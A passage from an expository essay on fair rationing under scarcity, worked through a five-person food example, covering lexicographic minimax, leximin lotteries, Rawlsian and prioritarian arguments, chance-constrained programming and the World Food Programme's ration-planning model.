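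Ogryczak and Lahoda add a second priority level that minimises the total shortfall. That empties the store but still allows D to end at 4 while A, B and C all reach 10. Lexicographic minimax instead makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest without worsening the first, and so on.

| Rule, when only 4 units can reach E | A | B | C | D | E | Left in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
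| Minimax (one of many plans) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Minimax, then smallest total (one of many) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Lexicographic minimax | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4 | 0 |

### One bound at a time

The planner can compute the last row by solving linear programs in rounds:

1. Find the smallest t that can serve as a common bound on everyone's shortfall.
2. Find the people who cannot do better than t without pushing someone else above it, and fix their shortfalls at t.
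3. Repeat with the people who are left, keeping the fixed shortfalls where they are, until everyone is fixed.

With the broken bridge, the first round gives t = 6 and fixes E. The second shares the remaining 14 units among A, B, C and D, who need 20 in total, and gives t = 1.5. None of the four can do better unless another does worse, so the procedure stops. In the original example, the first round gives t = 2.5 and fixes B, C, D and E, and there is nothing left for A in the second.

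Step 2 is easy to get wrong. In the first row of the table, C, D and E are all 6 short, but fixing all three shortfalls at 6 would leave 12 units in the store that could still help C and D. The planner has to test each person separately by minimising that person's shortfall while keeping everyone else's within t. If the minimum is below t, as it is for C and D, that person's shortfall is not fixed yet.

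At least one person always fails the test. If everyone could do better than t, there would be a plan for each person that put that person below t and nobody above it. Because the constraints are linear, the average of those plans would also be a possible plan, and it would put everyone below t at once. That can't happen, because t is the smallest common bound. Five people therefore need at most five rounds and 20 small programs, counting the tests.

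### Goods that cannot be split

The averaging argument fails when goods can't be divided. If two people each need a tent and there is only one, either of them could have it, so neither fails the test and the procedure never ends. Averaging the two plans would give each person half a tent.

Other methods exist for such cases, but they can be slow. When items are indivisible, making the worst-off person as well off as possible is NP-hard, even if each person's benefits add up across items. Under the same conditions, the largest total benefit is easy to find, because each item goes to whoever values it most.

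Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, avoid this problem by allowing lotteries. Leximin applies lexicographic minimax to benefits, making the smallest benefit as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Their method needs only a procedure that finds the plan with the largest weighted sum of benefits. It runs that procedure repeatedly with different weights and returns a lottery over plans that gives people leximin-optimal expected benefits. If the procedure guarantees only, say, 90% of the best sum, the lottery has the same 90% guarantee.

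The five people show what this can do. Take a medicine that works only as a full dose, for which an even draw among the six trios gave A a much better chance than E. The leximin lottery is different:

| People treated | Units used | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 16 | 2 in 7 |
| B, C, D | 18 | 2 in 7 |
| A, C, D | 16 | 1 in 7 |
| A, C, E | 18 | 1 in 7 |
| D, E | 18 | 1 in 7 |

Each person is in groups whose chances add up to 4 in 7, and no lottery can give everyone more. If A, B and C count 1 each and D and E count 2 each, no group the store can treat scores above 4, while all five people together score 7. The average score under any lottery is therefore at most 4, but it would be higher if everyone had a better chance than 4 in 7. This lottery's drawback is that one time in seven the store treats two people when it could have treated three.

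The draw is fair only in the chances it gives people. Afterwards, two or three people have no medicine, and a planner who repeated the draw every month would want to consider who lost last time.

### The price of equalising

In the original example, reducing the largest shortfall first doesn't increase the total shortfall, because each unit of food removes one unit of shortfall whoever receives it. It can increase the total when one person is harder to reach. If each unit for E takes two from the store, minimax brings B, C, D and E all to 6. B gets nothing, C gets 2, D gets 4, and E gets 6, which takes 12 from the store. The total shortfall is then 18, when it could have been 12.

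| Store units per unit delivered to E | Lowest level anyone ends at | Store units sent to E | Total shortfall | Least possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 28.2 | 12 |

Handing out nothing would leave a total shortfall of 30. In the last row, the planner has handed out the entire store and reduced the total shortfall by 1.8.

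### The Rawlsian case

The best-known argument for putting the worst off first comes from Rawls. Chen and Hooker (2020) summarise it for planners in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*. Suppose people agree on a policy from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Each of them must still be able to accept the policy afterwards. Rawls argues that nobody would accept being the worst off unless they would have been even worse off under any other policy, so the policy should make the worst position as good as possible. Applying the same reasoning to the second-worst position and then to the third leads from maximin to leximin.

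The argument doesn't quite work for each person individually. On the bad road, B ends at 6, level with the worst off, but would have had 10 under the sum rule, so B can truthfully say that another policy would have been better for them. The reply has to rely on the veil of ignorance, because B agreed without knowing whether they would be B or E, and E, the worst off under the sum rule, would get nothing.

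Someone behind the veil might still gamble on the sum rule, since with an equal chance of being each of the five, they would expect 7.6 units under it and 6.4 under minimax. Turning down the gamble is sensible if having nothing means starving. But when a unit for E takes ten from the store, minimax raises the worst position only from 0 to 1.8, which may not keep anyone alive either, and lowers the expected amount from 7.6 to 4.4. The argument for minimax is strongest when the worst position is bearable under it and unbearable under the alternatives.

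Rawls's own principle was narrower than the planner's rule. Chen and Hooker point out that he applied it only to social institutions and only to "primary goods", which are goods that any rational person would want. They think it can plausibly be extended to distribution in general, particularly when combined with a concern for efficiency, but a planner can't simply cite Rawls for that extension.

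Another difference is that Rawls compares how much people have, while the planner compares how far they are below a floor. The two comparisons agree only when the floors are equal. Take the earlier pair who have nothing and share a store of 10 units, one with a floor of 10 and the other, who is ill, with a floor of 20. Comparing what they have gives 5 units each. Comparing shortfalls gives all 10 to the ill person, which leaves both of them 10 short. Comparing shortfalls as percentages of the floor gives 3.3 to the first person and 6.7 to the ill person. The planner has to decide which of these measures "worst" refers to.

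### Losses to everyone else

Arrow objected that maximin lets a tiny gain for the worst off outweigh any loss to people above them, and the same objection applies to minimax. The loss is limited, since minimax never pushes anyone below the level that the worst-off person reaches, but that level can be very low. Suppose 101 people have nothing, the store holds 450 units, and one of the people lives at the end of a bad road. Without that person, the other hundred would get 4.5 units each. If delivering one unit to that person takes ten from the store, everyone ends at about 4.1, which many people would accept to avoid leaving anyone out. If it takes a thousand, everyone ends at about 0.4. The rule treats both cases alike, and would do so even if the hundred were a million.

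Reducing the largest shortfall first can also make the plan unstable. Ogryczak and Lahoda note that in lexicographic optimisation, an arbitrarily small change in the figures can change the best plan dramatically. If the road to E is closed, A, B, C and D share the 18 units and end at 9.5 each. If a thousandth of what is sent gets through, all 18 units are sent to E, who receives 0.018, and D ends at 2 instead of 9.5. A planner who uses this rule has to choose a threshold below which a gain doesn't count.

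The other common objection is that everyone may stay short, as all five do in the original example. This objection is decisive for a medicine that works only at full dose, as Frankfurt's example showed. For food, it depends on what the floor measures. If 10 units include a generous safety margin, leaving four people at 7.5 is much better than leaving D and E at 10 and C at 4. If people can't work or recover from illness below 9, all five suffer serious harm.

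### Equality up to a limit

A maximin policy makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, cite evidence that a majority finds maximin the most acceptable policy, at least in health care, and indirect evidence that most people think it unreasonable to carry it to the extreme. One compromise is to maximize the total benefit plus some multiple of the worst-off person's benefit, but Hooker and Williams object that nobody can say what the right multiple would be.

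Their model uses a limit, Δ, on the gap between people, measured in the same units as the benefit. For two people it maximises the smaller benefit while the gap is under Δ and the sum once the gap is larger. For n people it maximises

(n − 1)Δ + n·m + Σ max(0, uᵢ − m − Δ)

where uᵢ is person i's benefit and m is the smallest benefit anyone gets. Anyone within Δ of the worst off counts as if they had only m, so the planner can raise the score for all of them only by raising m. Anyone further ahead counts at their own level. The term (n − 1)Δ prevents a jump in the score when someone crosses the line. At Δ = 0 the formula reduces to the sum, and at a very large Δ it reduces to maximin.

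Suppose the planner sets Δ at 4 and counts each person's benefit as the level they reach, up to 10.

| Store units per unit delivered to E | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 (one of several plans) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

At three units for one, the equalising plan scores 16 + 24 = 40, and the best plan that gives E nothing scores 38. At four for one, equalising raises the lowest level only to 4 and scores 36, so the planner gives E nothing. The model avoids the bottomless pit, but E's allocation falls abruptly between those two rows, from 4.8 units to none.

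Chen and Hooker point out that it also shares a fault with plain minimax. Among the people within Δ of the worst off, only the lowest level affects the score. With the broken bridge and Δ = 4, the score would be the same whether D had 4 units or 8. Chen and Hooker therefore solve a series of problems. The first, which is Hooker and Williams's, settles the lowest level. Each later problem settles the next-lowest level, giving it extra weight, and the series ends when the next person is more than Δ above the worst off. Total benefit alone then determines what the remaining people get.

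Chen and Hooker tested this on a health budget that Hooker and Williams had used, with 33 groups of patients and treatments such as pacemakers, heart bypasses and kidney dialysis. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. When the limit Δ is 0, the budget pays for no dialysis, which is expensive for the benefit it brings, and patients average 7.54 years. Some dialysis is funded at a limit of only 0.3 years, which shows that many dialysis patients are nearly as badly off as the worst off. Once the limit reaches 13, all 12 dialysis groups are treated, pacemakers are no longer funded although they are fairly cheap, and the average is 5.94 years. With Hooker and Williams's version, the average never falls below 7.03 years on the same data, because that version leaves out most of the people in the priority group. Chen and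 Hooker warn that the costs and clinical data are outdated, so the figures illustrate the method and shouldn't guide hospital decisions.

A larger Δ doesn't always help the people near the bottom. In the other test, which assigns neighbourhoods to emergency shelters, some disadvantaged neighbourhoods became worse off as Δ rose from 15 to 22, because the priority group had grown to include better-off neighbourhoods that competed with them.

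*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes models that work in the opposite direction, maximising the total until inequality becomes unacceptable and only then turning to the worst off. The two approaches conflict when E is at the end of a very bad road. The gap between E and the others is widest there, so Hooker and Williams's model stops giving E priority, while the other models start to. A planner has to decide whether a wide gap means that equality is reducing the total too much or that maximising the total has caused too much inequality, and choosing a number for Δ doesn't settle that.

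Hooker and Williams call the choice of Δ "clearly judgemental" and expect people to disagree about it. They suggest computing the allocations for several values of Δ in typical cases, asking the people concerned which they prefer, and then using that value every time. This avoids arguing afresh about each person. But Δ limits the gap between people without limiting how much the others give up to close it. People who agree to a limit of 4 may not realise that they have agreed to give up three units of food for each unit E gets, and to stop at four, so the cases they look at should include a row like E's.

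## What does it mean to guarantee a floor only with some probability?

The rules so far start from a store that holds exactly 18 units. A planner who sets rations before the harvest, or before anyone knows whether the trucks will get through, doesn't have that figure. Such a planner can only promise that each person will probably reach the floor. Operations researchers write this promise as a chance constraint, a constraint that has to hold with at least a stated probability. For E it could be

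P(x_E ≥ 10) ≥ 0.9

where x_E is now the amount that reaches E on a given day, so E must get 10 units on at least nine days in ten. The general form is

P(gᵢ(x, b) ≥ 0) ≥ αᵢ

where x is the plan, b stands for everything the planner can't foresee, gᵢ is the margin by which constraint i holds, and αᵢ is the required probability.

Charnes and Cooper set out the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). It grew out of work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, as Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recount in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. The company had to schedule the production, storage and delivery of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. The modellers first treated the weather as an opponent in a game, but this gave it a "clairvoyant malevolence" that weather doesn't have. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather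 would produce more demand than it could meet. This had already happened several times, and extraordinary measures outside the company's control had relieved the crisis. With a chance constraint, the schedule had to meet demand almost all the time, and the modellers could leave the extraordinary measures out of the model.

Charnes and Cooper (1963) showed in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* that, under certain conditions, a planner can replace such a problem with one that contains no randomness. Suppose E needs 10 units on seven days in ten, 14 on two and 20 on one. A 90 per cent guarantee then means sending 14 every day, and it would still mean 14 if E needed 200 on the worst day.

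Authors differ on what α stands for. For Charnes and Cooper it is the probability that the constraint holds. In the documentation of mpi-sppy, a software package for planning under uncertainty, it is the probability with which the constraint is allowed to fail. *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models* (2025), a study of language models that write such programs, uses the first meaning in its formulas but describes α as the acceptable probability of violation. A planner who followed that description and entered 0.1 in the formulas, meaning to allow a 10% chance of failure, would require only a 10% chance that people reach their floors.

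### One promise each, or one for everybody

A planner with five people can write five individual chance constraints, each requiring one person's floor to hold with a stated probability. A joint chance constraint instead requires all five floors to hold at once with the stated probability. Miller and Wagner studied joint constraints in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

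If each of the five people falls short of their minimum on one day in ten, each has a 90 per cent guarantee. How often at least one of them is short depends on how much their bad days overlap.

| How the bad days fall | Days when someone is short | People short on such a day |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same days | 10% | 5 |
| Independently of one another | 41% | 1.2 on average |
| Never on the same day | 50% | 1 |

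An agency could truthfully tell each of the five that their ration is 90 per cent reliable while somebody goes short every other day.

A planner who doesn't know how the bad days overlap can secure a joint 90 per cent by splitting the permitted 10 per cent among the five people and guaranteeing each of them 98 per cent. Even if their bad days never coincide, somebody is short on at most five times 2 per cent of days. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that this split tends to be quite conservative in practice. If all five depend on the same truck, for example, their bad days coincide and the joint guarantee is 98 per cent, which is more than the planner promised. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains that planners split the constraint anyway because individual constraints are easier to compute.

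A joint guarantee implies the individual ones, but it isn't always better for the people it covers. It allows a plan under which all five people get nothing on the same tenth of days, yet rules out one under which each person is 1 unit short on a different tenth.

A looser promise covers everyone's rations together, for example by requiring that 90 per cent of them reach the floor. Five people receive fifty rations in ten days, so five may fail, and all five can be E's. E then goes short on half the days. The planner has a reason to choose E, because E's rations are the most expensive to deliver. The mpi-sppy documentation describes the same effect across situations, where a higher permitted failure rate makes the plan cheaper by letting the most expensive situations fail.

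### Who goes without on the tenth day

Suppose the store receives 30 units on nine days in ten and 18 on the tenth. If everyone reaches the floor on the nine days, the joint constraint and all five individual ones already hold at 90 per cent, and none of them restricts what happens on the tenth. The planner may fill D and E, bring B, C, D and E to 7.5, or leave all 18 units in the store, which is what the program will do if its objective is to minimise delivery costs.

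Charnes and colleagues consider it highly desirable that the exceptional situations stay implicit in the problem, so nobody has to identify them in advance. This saves an oil company a good deal of work. Here it means that E's minimum can go unmet on every bad day without anyone having decided that it should.

The main alternative is stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner also decides what to do when there is a shortfall and includes the expected cost in the objective. The planner then has to decide how heavily to penalize a missing unit, which again means choosing among the rules in the earlier sections.

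Conditional value at risk (CVaR) stays closer to the chance constraint but counts how deep the bad cases go. At the 90 per cent level, it is the average shortfall over the worst tenth of days. Suppose E can get food by truck or by mule:

| Route | Days at the floor | Shortfall on other days | 90% chance constraint | CVaR at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 90% | 10 | holds | 10 |
| Mule | 85% | 2 | fails | 2 |

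Only the truck satisfies the chance constraint, although it leaves E with nothing on one day in ten. The mule never brings less than 8 units, and minimising CVaR selects it.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 how to compute CVaR in a linear program. For a shortfall d at the 90 per cent level, it is the smallest value, over all t, of

t + (average of max(0, d − t)) / 0.1

For the mule, the formula gives 2 at t = 2, because the shortfall never exceeds 2. At t = 0 it gives 0.15 × 2 / 0.1 = 3, which is higher, so the answer is 2.

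CVaR doesn't settle who bears the shortfall, because the planner still has to choose what d measures. If d is the total across the five people, every plan that hands out the 18 units without surplus scores 12, and leaving them in the store scores 30. If d is the day's largest shortfall, filling A, B and C first scores 10, filling D and E scores 6, and the spread plan scores 2.5. CVaR averages over the worst tenth, so within that tenth, ten days with 1 unit missing count the same as one day with 10 missing. A planner who thinks one day without food is worse than ten days slightly short has to square the shortfalls first, as in the sum of squares.

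### When a forecast seems to make things worse

*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (R. A. Blau, 1974) gives an example in which a planner with a chance constraint seems to do worse by learning more. In the example, some information has a negative expected value, and perfect information has an even lower one.

This can happen in the five-person example. Suppose that on one day in ten a storm spoils two thirds of what the store sends to E, so that 30 units have to leave for 10 to arrive. The planner wants to send as little as possible while keeping E's 90 per cent guarantee. Without a forecast, 10 units a day is enough, because E reaches the floor whenever there is no storm. But if a free forecast arrives each morning and the guarantee has to hold given what the planner knows that morning, the planner has to send 30 units on a day when a storm is certain.

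| Forecast | Units sent on days without a warning | Units sent on days with a warning | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 10 |
| Predicts half the storms, no false alarms | 10 | 30 | 11 |
| Predicts every storm | 10 | 30 | 12 |

The partial forecast adds 1 unit a day to what the planner sends and the perfect one adds 2, the same order as in Blau's example. A vaguer forecast can add even more. If it warns on half of all days and a storm follows one warning in five, the planner has to send 30 units after every warning, which brings the average to 20 a day.

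Information normally can't hurt, because a planner can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that for planners who work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one, free information never lowers the value they can guarantee as long as they may ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it.

Charnes and colleagues distinguish a conditional constraint, like the one in the table, from a total constraint, which has to hold only over all days together. Under a total constraint, the forecast does help the planner, but it hurts E. The planner sends 10 units on clear days and nothing on storm days, so the average amount sent falls to 9 units and E still reaches the floor on nine days in ten. E now gets nothing in a storm, whereas 3.3 units got through in every storm before the forecast.

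The conditional constraint has its own drawback, since it gives the planner a reason to avoid information. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020) analyse this for engineers in *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*. If a regulation forces a manager to repair a structure once its estimated probability of failure passes a limit, the manager may refuse a free inspection and even pay to avoid one. They cite an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. An agency with a conditional guarantee has the same reason not to ask about the road to E. Near the limit, information that barely changes the estimate can also matter a great deal. If the estimated chance of a storm rises from 9.9 to 10.1 per cent, the planner has to send 30 units instead of 10.

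With the perfect forecast in the table, only the store is worse off, by 2 units a day, and E reaches the floor every day instead of nine days in ten. The planner's objective includes the store's loss but not E's gain, because the constraint requires only 90 per cent, and exceeding it adds nothing to the objective.

Operations researchers argued about such examples for more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper answered Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson compared chance constraints with recourse models and called chance constraints seriously deficient as a modelling technique. Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that the critics had analysed their own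 example incorrectly. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and Thompson called this criticism tangential to their conclusions.

Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly in 1985 by giving the planner a utility function, under which information never has negative value. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that this changes the problem and so doesn't refute Blau. Jagannathan answered with a counterexample to one of LaValle's claims. LaValle's general point seems right for E. Adding a penalty for E's shortfall makes the forecast worth having, but the penalty replaces the guarantee.

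### Drawing lots on the tenth day

The weather isn't the only possible source of chance, since a planner can also draw lots to decide whom to serve. Take again the medicine that works only as a full dose. In the previous section, a lottery over groups gave each of the five people a 4 in 7 chance. Other lotteries do the same, such as this one, with chances in sevenths:

| Group treated | Units used | Chance | A | B | C | D | E |
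|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 18 | 2 | 2 | | 2 | | 2 |
| B, C, D | 18 | 2 | | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| A, B, E | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | 1 |
| A, B, D | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| D, E | 18 | 1 | | | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The earlier proof that no lottery can give everyone more than a 4/7 chance counted D and E twice each. Under that scoring, a lottery that gives everyone 4/7 can use only groups with the top score of 4. D and E alone form one such group, and the others all have three members. Since five people each have a 4/7 chance, the lottery treats 20/7 people on average, which is 1/7 less than three. It must therefore treat D and E alone with probability 1/7.

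A planner who insists on treating three people every time can still draw lots, but no group of three contains both D and E, so they can't both have more than a 50% chance of treatment.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | People treated on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Even draw among the six trios | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Most equal draw that always treats three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
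| Equal chances | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 2.86 |

When the store is short, giving all five people equal chances guarantees each of them the medicine with a probability of 57 per cent. It gives no joint guarantee that all five will be treated, because two or three people go untreated in every outcome. If the store is short on only one day in ten, then over seventy days each person gets the medicine on the 63 good days and, on average, on 4 of the 7 bad ones, or 95.7 per cent of days. No plan can give every person a higher individual guarantee than that, and no joint guarantee can exceed 90 per cent.

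An individual guarantee of 95 per cent would therefore restrict the tenth day after all, because nobody could fall below the floor on more than half of the bad days. This is an improvement for medicine but could do harm for food. The spread plan leaves all five below the floor on every bad day, so it guarantees each only 90 per cent and violates the constraint. The planner would have to bring two or three people to 10 each time and leave the others with less, which is the same fault the headcount rule has.

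### Chances or outcomes

Someone who cares about outcomes may see no point in a lottery. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes judging a risky plan ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, from judging it ex post, by what people end up with in each possible outcome. An ex post version of the headcount rule ranks plans by the expected number of people at or above the threshold. That number is 2.86 for the equal lottery, so the rule ranks it below always treating A, B and C. It ranks the two other draws no higher than always treating A, B and C.

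John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism required society to rank risky plans by expected value, a requirement that Adler and colleagues call the social expected utility hypothesis. Each outcome gets a number, and a plan's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. If helping Ann is exactly as good as helping Bob, then tossing a coin to decide whom to help must be exactly as good too. In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi, Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is better than simply helping Ann, because it gives Bob a chance.

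The floor in the next table is 2, and each plan depends on a coin toss.

| Plan | Ann if heads, tails | Bob if heads, tails | Both reach the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Ann | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | never |
| One or the other | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | never |
| Both or neither | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | half the time |

One person reaches the floor on average under each plan. Diamond prefers "one or the other" to "always Ann". The economist Marc Fleurbaey goes further and prefers "both or neither" to "one or the other", because it never leaves one person worse off than the other. An individual guarantee, which gives each person at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching the floor, rules out only "always Ann". A joint guarantee, which requires at least a 50 per cent chance that both reach it, allows only "both or neither", so choosing between the two constraints means taking a side in this dispute.

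Adler and colleagues rank "one or the other" and "both or neither" equally. They argue that moving Bob's good result from tails to heads changes neither person's prospects, so nobody has a claim against it. They hold that a comparison should ignore anyone the choice doesn't affect. In their example, evidence that Cleopatra had a miserable life shouldn't change today's policy. This is a strong argument if Ann and Bob never meet. If Ann would share her food with Bob, "one or the other" is clearly better, though the amounts in the table would then be wrong.

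The philosopher John Broome explains what the coin toss adds by arguing that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to something indivisible, giving it to Ann is unfair to Bob. A fair lottery reduces the unfairness, because an equal chance is a partial substitute for the good itself, but some unfairness remains because the loser still goes without. If E's claim is stronger than A's, the same reasoning favours a lottery weighted towards E over one with equal chances.

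Broome also points out that Diamond's preference needn't conflict with expected utility, because losing a fair draw and never being considered can count as different outcomes for Bob, with different values. This answer is consistent, but it requires outcomes to include how they came about, which can't be read from the final amounts in a solver's output.

Valuing the draw itself can also lead to an endless series of draws. Suppose the coin has come up heads and the planner is about to hand Ann the medicine. If tossing a coin was better than giving it to her outright, tossing again would seem better now, and so on. Defenders of the draw sensibly reply that Bob has had his chance, but this too makes the history part of what the planner values.

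When the planner hands out food repeatedly, the lottery table can be used as a rota for seven bad days. Everyone is then served exactly four times without depending on luck, so the amounts people receive differ from what they would get if the planner always served A, B and C. A rota can't replace a draw for a treatment that people need once and immediately.

### Strict priority when the outcome is uncertain

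A planner who judges outcomes may also want to give the floor strict priority. Adler and colleagues prove that no complete ranking of risky plans satisfies all three of these conditions:

- Strong Pareto for no risk: when nothing is uncertain, a plan is better if somebody gains and nobody loses.
- The social expected utility hypothesis.
- Ex post absolute priority: the planner first compares plans as if everyone above the threshold were exactly at it, and considers gains above it only to break ties.

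To prove this, suppose the threshold is 10, E is at some level between 9 and 10, and everyone else is at either 11 or 12. By strong Pareto, the outcome gets a higher number when the others are at 12 than when they are at 11, so each level for E has a gap between two numbers. By absolute priority, a higher level for E beats a lower one whatever the others have, so the gaps for different levels never overlap. But there are uncountably many levels between 9 and 10, and only countably many separate gaps fit on a number line, because each contains a fraction that no other gap contains, so no assignment of numbers can work.

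The proof relies on levels that vary continuously. If wellbeing came in a limited number of steps, a large enough weight on the floor would satisfy all three conditions, much as large weights can imitate a ranking in goal programming. But strict priority has a drawback under uncertainty whether or not levels are continuous. Suppose one plan puts everyone at 10 for certain, and another puts everyone at 20, except for a 1 per cent chance that everyone ends at 9. Each person's expected level under the gamble is 19.89, yet absolute priority selects the certain 10, and would do so however small the shortfall or its probability. A 90 per cent chance constraint accepts the gamble, and would still accept it if the bad outcome were 0 instead of 9, because it limits only the probability of a shortfall, not its size.

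Since the three conditions conflict, every way of ranking risky plans has to drop or weaken at least one of them.

| Ranking | What comes first | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post sufficientarian | Smallest expected weighted shortfall, with gains above the threshold as a tie-breaker | Expected utility across the threshold; small changes can cause large shifts in policy |
| Ex post headcount | Largest expected number of people at or above the threshold | Strong Pareto, even for gains below the threshold |
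| Ex post upper-limit | Smallest expected weighted shortfall, with nothing above the threshold counted | Strong Pareto, but only for gains above the threshold |
| Ex post prioritarian | Largest expected sum of wellbeing, with gains counting for more at lower levels | Absolute priority |

The first and third rows use the shortfalls from the total-gap rankings described earlier, averaged over the possible outcomes. The upper-limit version ignores anything above the floor, which suits a planner short of food, because with 18 units and a need of 30 little will be above it. With squared shortfalls and food as the measure of wellbeing, this version chooses the spread plan on the tenth day, where the chance constraint leaves the choice open. It also counts a rare shortfall in proportion to its probability.

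The four rankings neither reward nor penalize a draw between equally good outcomes, so a planner can use any of them to choose among outcomes and draw lots when the best ones tie. If the planner ranks by headcount, three people get the medicine every time, and the most equal draw gives A, B and C each a 2 in 3 chance and D and E each a 1 in 2 chance. Raising D's and E's chances to 4 in 7 would mean one fewer treatment in every seven bad days, on average.

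## What does a food aid agency do when rations run short?

The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, faces the five-person problem with millions of people. When donors give less than a plan costs, its staff have to decide whose rations to cut and by how much. They have a planning model that calculates rations, written guidance on sharing a shortage, and an outside evaluation that went to WFP's board in early 2026.

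### The size of the gap

In November 2025, WFP (2025) put the cost of reaching 110 million people in 2026 at $13 billion. Those people were a third of everyone short of food, and the agency warned that it might receive only about half the money, as Al-Monitor (2025) reported. A year later the appeal had raised only half of the money, according to Reuters' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* (2026), and WFP planned to help 91 million people in 2027 for $12 billion.

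The agency therefore leaves most hungry people out of its plan, and then finds that its money doesn't cover the people who are in it. Since 2024 it has asked country offices to plan around the funding they can realistically expect, but the funding gap was still 66 per cent in October 2025, according to the evaluation summary that WFP (2026) gave its board. Like lowering a minimum, taking people out of a plan reduces the shortfall only on paper.

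In October 2026 WFP cut the number of people it helps in Gaza from 1.6 million to 1.1 million and halved the rations of those who remained (Anews, *UN food agency cuts Gaza assistance by one-third amid funding shortages*, 2026). WFP called this a cut of about one-third, which is the fall in the number of people, but the amount of food fell much more. According to National Herald's *Funding crisis forces World Food Programme to cut food aid to Gaza*, the number of people who get flour and ration boxes dropped from 1.1 million to 600,000 a month, and each family now gets one box instead of two. If boxes and families stayed the same size, WFP is handing out about 27 per cent as many boxes as before.

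Elsewhere the agency reduced the number of people it helps. In September it halved that number in the West Bank, from 400,000 to 200,000. In May it withdrew emergency aid from seven of Syria's 14 governorates and ended a bread subsidy that had reached up to four million people a day, according to UN News' *Funding shortfalls force deep cuts to Syria food assistance*.

### How the planning model handles a shortfall

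WFP's planners design rations with Optimus, a web application that Peters, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *The Nutritious Supply Chain*, describe in detail. It runs a linear program in which a few variables must be whole numbers. The program decides what goes into the food basket, where to buy it and how to move it, usually at the lowest total cost. The central variable is R_k, the grams of food k that each person receives per day. Every nutrient l has a soft floor:

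Σ_k (nutval_kl × R_k) = nutreq_l × (1 − S_l + O_l)

Here nutval_kl is the amount of nutrient l in a gram of food k, and nutreq_l is a person's daily requirement for that nutrient. S_l and O_l are the deviation variables of goal programming. They measure the basket's shortfall and excess as fractions of the requirement. For example, 350 grams of rice supply 1,260 of the 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) that a person needs, so a ration of that rice alone would have S = 0.4 for energy.

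The planners track eleven nutrients and give each basket a nutrient value score, the average of 1 − S_l across all eleven. This applies the sum rule, with equal weights, to nutrients instead of people. A basket with no vitamin C and enough of everything else scores 91 per cent. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the score can hide a missing nutrient, and that a lack of energy, protein or fat is often more serious than a lack of vitamins. For general rations they therefore cap the shortfall in each of those three at 10 per cent. The cap can't have applied everywhere, because one of the baskets they offered WFP's managers in Yemen supplies only 80 per cent of the calories.

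In one operation, supplying 95 per cent of the nutrients instead of all of them cut the monthly cost by 18.7 per cent, from $10.8 million to $8.8 million. With that basket, WFP could absorb a funding cut of the same size and still serve everyone, or keep its original budget and serve more people. Peters and colleagues estimate that it could serve 15 to 20 per cent more, though dividing the first cost by the second gives about 23 per cent.

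The last 5 per cent is probably so expensive because cheap staples lack certain nutrients. None of the four cereals the paper compares for Nigeria contains any iodine, vitamin A or vitamin C. The 95 per cent is an average across eleven nutrients, so the shortfalls can total 55 percentage points. These could be spread thinly across all the nutrients or fall entirely on one, leaving someone without more than half of the vitamin A they need.

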